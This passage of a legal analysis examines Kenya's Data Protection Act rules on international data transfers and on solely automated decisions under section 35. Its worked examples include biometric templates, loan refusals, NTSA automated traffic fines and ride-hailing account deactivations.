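The companies could not rely on the rule that silence counts as approval, because the ODPC responded six days after their lawyers sent the DPIA on 17 June 2022, with its directive to restrict processing.

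### The rules on transfers abroad

The Act's rules on transfers do not fit together neatly. Section 25(h) allows a transfer with either proof of adequate safeguards or the data subject's consent. Section 48, in Kenya Law's text, allows one "only where" certain conditions are met, and consent is not among them:

- under section 48(a), the organisation has given the Data Commissioner proof of appropriate safeguards
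- under section 48(b), it has given proof of appropriate safeguards, "including jurisdictions with commensurate data protection laws"
- under section 48(c), the transfer is necessary for a listed purpose, such as a contract with the data subject, a legal claim, a matter of public interest or the organisation's compelling legitimate interests

The paragraphs of section 48 are not joined by "and" or "or", but they make sense only as alternatives, since section 48(b) repeats most of section 48(a). Regulation 40 confirms this by allowing a transfer based on appropriate safeguards, an adequacy decision (a finding by the Data Commissioner that the destination protects data well enough), necessity or consent. An organisation can rely on consent only when the other three are unavailable, and it must first explain the risks (regulation 46(1)).

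The regulations are less strict than the Act about proof. An organisation can rely on a binding legal instrument that gives essentially equivalent protection, or on its own conclusion that the safeguards are appropriate. It must document each transfer and give the records to the ODPC on request (regulation 41). Section 48(a) of the Act requires the organisation to have given proof to the Data Commissioner even without a request, so a careful company would send the proof before transferring the data.

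Regulation 42 automatically treats some countries as having appropriate safeguards. A country can qualify by ratifying the African Union's data protection convention, even if it barely enforces it. Only African states can join the convention, so Germany cannot qualify this way despite its strict privacy law. A country can also qualify through a reciprocal data protection agreement with Kenya.

### Stricter conditions for sensitive data

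For sensitive data, including biometric data, section 49(1) requires both the data subject's consent and "confirmation of appropriate safeguards", but does not specify who must give the confirmation. It is most likely the Data Commissioner, although under regulation 42 a destination on its list appears to need no individual confirmation.

An employer may have a lawful basis other than consent for using workers' fingerprints in Kenya, but it would still need their consent to store the fingerprints abroad. The AI Guidance Note rules out relying on employees' consent, so an employer that follows both rules would have to keep the fingerprints in Kenya.

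If a hospital needs to send an unconscious patient's scans to a specialist in India in an emergency, section 48(c)(v) permits the transfer to protect the patient's vital interests. However, section 49(1), taken literally, forbids it because the patient cannot consent. A court would probably find a way to allow the transfer, but the Act does not clearly provide one.

The Data Commissioner can also ask an organisation to show that its safeguards work, and can prohibit, suspend or set conditions on a transfer (section 49(2) and (3)). This is a clearer power to intervene than the ODPC has over a DPIA.

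### How the Worldcoin court read section 48

Worldcoin's consent form covered transfers to several countries, including the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and Germany (paragraph 78). The court found no evidence that the companies had complied with section 48 and held that the transfers were unlawful (paragraphs 192 and 193).

But the judge described section 48 as much stricter than it is. According to paragraph 192, the section prohibits transfers unless the Data Commissioner has determined that the receiving country protects data adequately. That is only one of the four grounds for transfer in regulation 40. If it were the only ground, Worldcoin would have needed a separate finding for each country, and a Kenyan travel agent could not send a customer's name to a hotel in Zanzibar until the Data Commissioner had assessed Tanzania.

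The text of the Act should prevail over this paraphrase. The judge did not explain why the other grounds would not count. She did not need the stricter rule to decide the case, because the users' consent was invalid and the companies had therefore failed section 49(1).

The ODPC does not seem to have adopted the stricter rule. Part 7.9 of the AI Guidance Note, published fourteen months after the judgment, tells organisations to assess the destination themselves and allows contractual clauses or binding corporate rules where they cannot establish adequacy. It does not mention the consent that section 49(1) requires for sensitive data, so a company that relied on part 7.9 alone to send voiceprints abroad could breach the Act.

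### An example: face templates in a foreign cloud

A Nairobi payments company might plan to have customers log in with their faces and to store the face templates with a cloud provider in Ireland.

The company first needs a DPIA because it will process biometric data. If it submits the report on 1 March and hears nothing, it can start on 30 April.

The company must then ask each customer for consent to the transfer, separately from consent to face recognition, and explain the risks. Customers need a real alternative, such as logging in with a PIN. If a customer refuses the transfer, the company can keep that customer's template in Kenya or not create one.

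The company also needs safeguards. Ireland cannot ratify the African Union convention, so without a reciprocal agreement or an adequacy decision the company would have to rely mainly on its contract with the provider. The contract must limit the provider to the company's instructions (section 42(2)(b)) and bar it from sending the templates to another country without authorisation (regulation 47). The restriction on transfers matters if, for example, the provider's support staff work in a third country. The company should send the contract and its assessment of the safeguards to the ODPC and ask for confirmation, because section 49(1) does not make clear whether the company's own assessment is enough.

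Under the Worldcoin court's paraphrase, none of this would be enough unless the Data Commissioner found that Ireland protects data adequately. The company could avoid the transfer rules by storing the templates on a server in Kenya, but it would still need the DPIA.

### Data that must stay in Kenya

Section 50 lets the Cabinet Secretary require certain processing to take place only through servers or data centres in Kenya, to protect the state's strategic interests or its revenue. Regulation 26 applies this requirement to identity systems, elections, public finance, protected computer systems, basic education (including early childhood education), and primary and secondary health care.

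The regulation is less strict than the section because it lets an organisation either process the data in Kenya or store "at least one serving copy" there. A clinic may therefore use a foreign records system if it keeps a working copy in a Kenyan data centre and meets the transfer rules.

Regulation 26 lists identity systems first. But civil registration entities are exempt, so the regulation may not bind the bodies that run the national identity system unless another law imposes the same rule on them.

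### The adequacy talks with the European Union

Kenya and the European Commission opened talks on an adequacy decision in May 2024. A favourable decision would let European organisations send personal data to Kenya without special contracts, which would help Kenyan outsourcing firms that handle European customers' records. The Commission considers, among other things, the regulator's independence and the state's access to data, so the Act's broad exemption for national security and public interest could be an obstacle.

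A European decision would not authorise transfers from Kenya to the European Union. Those would require either a separate finding about the European Union by the Data Commissioner under regulation 44 or a reciprocal agreement between Kenya and the European Union under regulation 42. Even then, the payments company would need each customer's consent before sending a face template to Ireland.

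## Section 35: decisions made solely by machine

Section 35 of the Act restricts decisions made solely by software, such as who gets a loan, a job or an insurance payout, even when the organisation holds the personal data lawfully. People affected by such a decision can ask for a review.

### When the right applies

Section 35(1), as published by Kenya Law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", that have legal effects for them or significantly affect them.

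The word "solely" causes the most difficulty. Regulation 22(1) of the General Regulations, as printed in the Laws of Kenya, defines an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement". The ODPC's AI Guidance Note uses a broader definition, which covers decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement. Under the regulation's definition, a company could avoid the rules by having someone click "confirm".

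The AI Guidance Note's definition fits the Act better. Section 35 depends on what a decision is based on, and a decision that a clerk copies from a screen is still based solely on the machine's output. The regulation's definition also applies only "in this regulation", so it does not control the meaning of section 35.

The decision must also have a legal effect or otherwise affect the person significantly. A legal effect can be small, so a traffic fine of KSh 500 counts because it changes what the motorist owes. For significant effects, Part 6.6 of the AI Guidance Note lists decisions on credit, employment, insurance, housing, healthcare, education and access to public services.

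Section 2 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone. Its examples include race, pregnancy, health, age, disability, religion, dress and language, as well as preferences, behaviour and movements. The AI Guidance Note's definition instead lists performance at work, economic situation and reliability, which employers and lenders usually want to predict.

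The difference between the two definitions matters little for lenders, because a credit score is profiling under both. The Act introduces its examples with "in particular", so profiling is not limited to those examples. The AI Guidance Note's list has no such words, so a model that guesses people's religion may fall outside the note's definition, but it is still profiling under the Act. Section 35 also covers automated decisions that involve no profiling.

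### The three exceptions

Under section 35(2), the right does not apply if:

- a controller needs to take the decision in order to make or carry out a contract with the data subject
- a law that binds the controller authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards
- the decision is based on the data subject's consent

The contract exception depends on how strictly a court reads "necessary". A lender has to decide whether to lend, but that does not mean a machine has to decide alone. A lender that makes thousands of small loans a day could argue that human checks would make these loans too slow and expensive to offer. That argument is plausible for a KSh 2,000 loan that someone wants within minutes, but weak for a mortgage that takes weeks to arrange anyway.

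Under Part 5.2 of the AI Guidance Note, a lender that uses AI to assess an application may rely on contract as its lawful basis for processing the applicant's data under section 30. Part 5.2 does not settle whether the lender can do without a human decision-maker.

The exception for authorising laws applies only if the law both authorises the decision and protects the people it affects, so a public body probably cannot rely on a general power to run a service or punish offences.

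The AI Guidance Note narrows the consent exception by rejecting consent given as a condition of access to a service. A lending app therefore cannot rely on a consent box that every applicant must tick, and regulation 4(4), which is binding, leads to much the same result. A lender could still rely on consent if it offered a real choice, such as between an automated decision in one minute and a loan officer's decision in two days.

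Part 6.6 of the AI Guidance Note requires meaningful human involvement in every decision that significantly affects someone, and does not mention the exceptions in section 35. A guideline cannot remove exceptions that Parliament enacted, so a lender that meets an exception may still make such decisions solely by machine.

### Notice and review

The exceptions in section 35(2) apply only to subsection (1), so people keep some protection even when an exception applies. Subsections (3) and (4) cover every solely automated decision with a legal or significant effect. They matter most when an exception applies, because otherwise the decision is already unlawful.

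The controller or processor must notify the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it took the decision solely by automated processing. The person can then ask it to reconsider the decision or to take a new one that is not based solely on automated processing. The controller or processor must consider the request and any relevant information the person provides, comply with the request, and tell the person in writing what it did and what the outcome was (section 35(4)).

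A controller cannot refuse to take a new decision, though it can reach the same result again. Asking for a new decision is usually safer than asking for reconsideration, because section 35 does not expressly require a human to reconsider the original decision. Regulation 22(2)(i) partly closes this gap by entitling people to human intervention and a chance to give their views.

The Act doesn't specify a number of days for any of these steps. Section 35(3)(b) lets the person make the request "after a reasonable period", which taken literally would force them to wait before asking. Parliament almost certainly meant "within", which is how CIPIT interprets it in *A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda*. Uganda's law gives people 21 days from notification.

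The rights of access and correction have fixed deadlines and can help in the meantime. A controller must comply with a request for access to personal data within seven days (regulation 9(4)), and part 6.2 of the AI Guidance Note extends access to scores and inferences. If the controller accepts that the data is wrong, it must correct the data within fourteen days (regulation 10(4)).

Organisations that collect data must tell people about the rights listed in section 26, but that list omits the right in section 35, so many people will not know about it. A draft amendment bill would make it an explicit data subject right, according to Vellum's *Revisiting the Data Protection Act, 2019*. The right already seems enforceable, because section 35(1) expressly creates "a right" and the ODPC can serve an enforcement notice for a breach of any provision of the Act. Vellum argues, however, that the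 Act does not formally recognise the right as enforceable.

### What regulation 22 adds

Section 35(5) lets the Cabinet Secretary make regulations to safeguard people against solely automated decisions. Regulation 22 therefore has a firmer basis in the Act than the regulation on compensation that Justice Andayi doubted in *Nutrihealth*. Besides human intervention, it requires organisations to:

- tell people when they use automated decision-making, and give meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences
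- let people oppose profiling
- prevent errors, and have measures in place to correct inaccuracies
- use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures
- process data in a way that "eliminates discriminatory effects and bias"

Some of these duties are impossible to meet if read literally. Regulation 22(2)(e), for example, would require a credit model to make no errors, and no credit model meets that standard. Regulation 22(2)(g) also requires measures to "minimise the risk of errors", which would be pointless if regulation 22(2)(e) already ruled out every error. A court would probably require organisations to test their systems properly and fix the faults they find.

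The duty to eliminate discriminatory effects is harder to interpret. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two ethnic groups, and 90 people in the first group would repay but only 80 in the second. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people, and so would refuse the second group twice as often as the first. To approve both groups at the same rate, the lender would have to turn away reliable borrowers in the first group or lend to people in the second who would default.

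Regulation 22 does not specify when a result counts as free of discriminatory effects. In an example in part 4.1 of the AI Guidance Note, the ODPC describes a lender that tests for "unjustified adverse outcomes" for groups of applicants, which implies that a lender can justify some differences between groups. But to run the test, the lender may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive data.

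### Where the AI Guidance Note goes further

Section 35 does not require the controller to explain a decision. Regulation 22 requires information about the system's logic, and a lender might meet this requirement by publishing a general description of its model. The AI Guidance Note also requires a meaningful explanation of the individual decision on request (part 6.6). For credit scoring, this means the main factors behind the score (part 9). An applicant learns much more from "your income fell in each of the last three months" than from "we analyse your transaction history".

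The checklist in Annex 1 extends human review to AI systems that "significantly contribute" to decisions. It therefore applies when a bank officer reads the whole file and treats a credit score as one factor, even though section 35 does not. Regulation 36(e) gives this wider requirement some support. It lists human intervention to reduce bias in automated decision-making as an element of fairness, without limiting it to solely automated decisions.

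Section 35 also covers some systems that appear to combine human and machine decisions. If software ranks 500 job applicants and a manager considers only the top 20, the software alone has rejected the other 480.

Under the AI Guidance Note, the human reviewer must have authority to reverse or modify the decision (part 6.6), and the organisation must set standards for reviewers' competence and the information they receive (part 11).

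### Comparison with the GDPR

Section 35 creates the same basic right, with the same three exceptions, as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Article 22 covers decisions with legal or "similarly" significant effects. Section 35 omits the word "similarly", so it may cover somewhat less serious decisions.

Section 35 requires a written notice after each decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It also gives people a review even when a law authorises the decision. Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention only under the contract and consent exceptions, and leaves the safeguards for decisions authorised by law to that law.

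Section 35 has no separate limit on automated decisions that use sensitive data, so an organisation in Kenya has to satisfy only the Act's ordinary rules on such data. Article 22(4) of the GDPR generally forbids these decisions unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for a substantial public interest. Adopting that limit would affect Kenyan lenders more than European ones, because the Act's definition of sensitive data includes property details and marital status, which lenders commonly ask about.

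### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose a shopkeeper applies through an app for a KSh 50,000 loan to buy stock. The lender's model analyses her mobile money history and rejects the application within seconds.

The model profiled her, and no person took part in the decision. The refusal probably has no legal effect, since she had no right to the loan, but it significantly affects her because she cannot restock without the loan. Section 35(1) therefore applies unless the lender can rely on an exception. The lender would probably argue that the automated decision was necessary for entering into a contract.

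Even if that argument succeeds, the lender must notify her in writing that a machine alone made the decision. A text message that reads only "your application was unsuccessful" is not enough.

The applicant asks the lender for a new decision by a person, the main reasons for the refusal and a copy of her data. The copy shows that the model had only two months of transactions because she had recently changed her phone number. She sends the lender a year of records from the old number.

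A loan officer must consider those records and make a new decision. The lender then tells her in writing what the officer did and whether she will get the loan. It does not have to lend to her. If it ignores her request or just runs the same model again, she can complain to the ODPC.

Suppose a clerk had confirmed the refusal. The clerk handles 600 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds, and has approved every output of the model. The lender could argue that the clerk's involvement takes the decision outside regulation 22. That argument would be weak under section 35 if the clerk sees only the model's score and cannot change the result.

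A clerk who always agrees with the model may still be reviewing its decisions properly, because the model might be right every time. To find out, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner would need to look at what the clerk reads, how long the review takes and whether anyone has ever been allowed to disagree.

A fingerprint or face check can raise the same issue. Suppose a clinic admits patients only after a fingerprint match, and the scanner rejects a farmer whose fingerprints have worn down. The check is automated processing, though probably not profiling, because it only verifies who he is. If nobody at the desk can override the result, the clinic has denied him healthcare based solely on automated processing.

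If a clinic's scanner rejects a patient, the clinic must give him written notice and a review, and a "reasonable period" for someone who needs treatment may be only minutes. The clinic would do better to let staff check his identity card on the spot, so that a failed match alone never decides whether he is treated. Even a scanner that wrongly rejects 1% of patients would turn away 100 people for every 10,000 visits.

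### Automated traffic fines

A limited web search found no court judgment or ODPC determination that applies section 35. It did not cover every determination, so one may exist. The closest case it found concerns traffic fines.

On 9 March 2026 the National Transport and Safety Authority (NTSA) launched a system that used cameras, AI and number-plate recognition to detect traffic offences and notify motorists by text message. JURIST's *High Court suspends automated traffic fines system, testing due process rights* (2026) describes it as fully automated. Fines ranged from KSh 500 to KSh 10,000, and motorists who did not pay within seven days risked being charged interest and losing access to NTSA services.

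Sheria Mtaani, a civil society group, and the lawyer Shadrack Wambui challenged the system in petition E165 of 2026. On 12 March Justice Mwamuye, who had earlier dismissed Arunda's petition, suspended the system until the court could hear the case. According to Nation's *High Court suspends NTSA's instant fines*, the order covers penalties "produced through algorithmic or other automated decision-making systems".

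The order is temporary and does not decide whether the system was lawful. The petitioners relied on the constitutional rights to fair administrative action and a fair hearing (Articles 47 and 50). They also argued that fining people with no possibility of human intervention breached statutory rules on transparency in automated decisions, according to TechMoran's *High Court Halts NTSA’s Automated Traffic Fine System Over Tech Concerns* (2026). It is unclear whether they cited section 35 by number.

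Section 35 would fit these facts well if no officer checked the evidence before a fine was issued, because a fine has a legal effect. Since the motorist has neither signed a contract with the NTSA nor consented, the NTSA would need a law that authorises automated fines and contains suitable safeguards. Human review would also address one of the petitioners' complaints, that the system treats a vehicle's registered owner as the offender even if someone else was driving.

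The NTSA could reply that the Act's public interest exemption applies. Regulation 56(b) extends that exemption to "taking appropriate action in relation to suspected unlawful activity". A broad reading would exempt most automated law enforcement from section 35, in the area where people may need its protection most. But section 51(2) exempts only processing that is necessary, and the NTSA would struggle to show that it cannot have an officer review the photographs. The constitutional arguments do not depend on the Act, so they would still be available even if the exemption applied.

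In October 2026 an NTSA director said the fines were still on hold because of court cases, Capital FM reported. The NTSA also moved to suspend at least 300,000 driving licences over unpaid instant fines. On 2 December a transport tribunal barred the suspensions until a hearing on 9 December, according to Capital FM.

### Ride-hailing account blocks

Drivers for ride-hailing apps can lose their income when a company blocks their accounts. In 2023 the Transport Licensing Appeals Board ordered Bolt to compensate a driver named Kennedy Wainaina Mbugua for 168 days without work. Capital FM reported a rate of KSh 6,000 a day, which comes to just over KSh 1 million.

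The case concerned fair procedure under transport regulations, not section 35. Shahidi News (2023) reported that Bolt deactivated Mbugua's account in retaliation for complaining about a breach of his data privacy. This suggests that a person made the decision, in which case section 35 would not have helped him, but it is unclear from the reports whether software played a part.

Techweez's *Why Kenyan Drivers Are Taking Uber and Bolt to Court* (2025) reported that in November 2025 a drivers' union announced a petition against Uber and Bolt over "arbitrary account deactivations" and algorithmic control, and notified the ODPC. The complaint does not show how many deactivations were solely automated.

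The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had fully automated some deactivations of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. It fined the company €824.99 million in August 2026, and Uber announced an appeal, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*. Kenyan drivers could make a similar argument under section 35 if they could show how the companies block accounts. A driver could start by requesting the data behind a deactivation, which the company would have seven days to provide.
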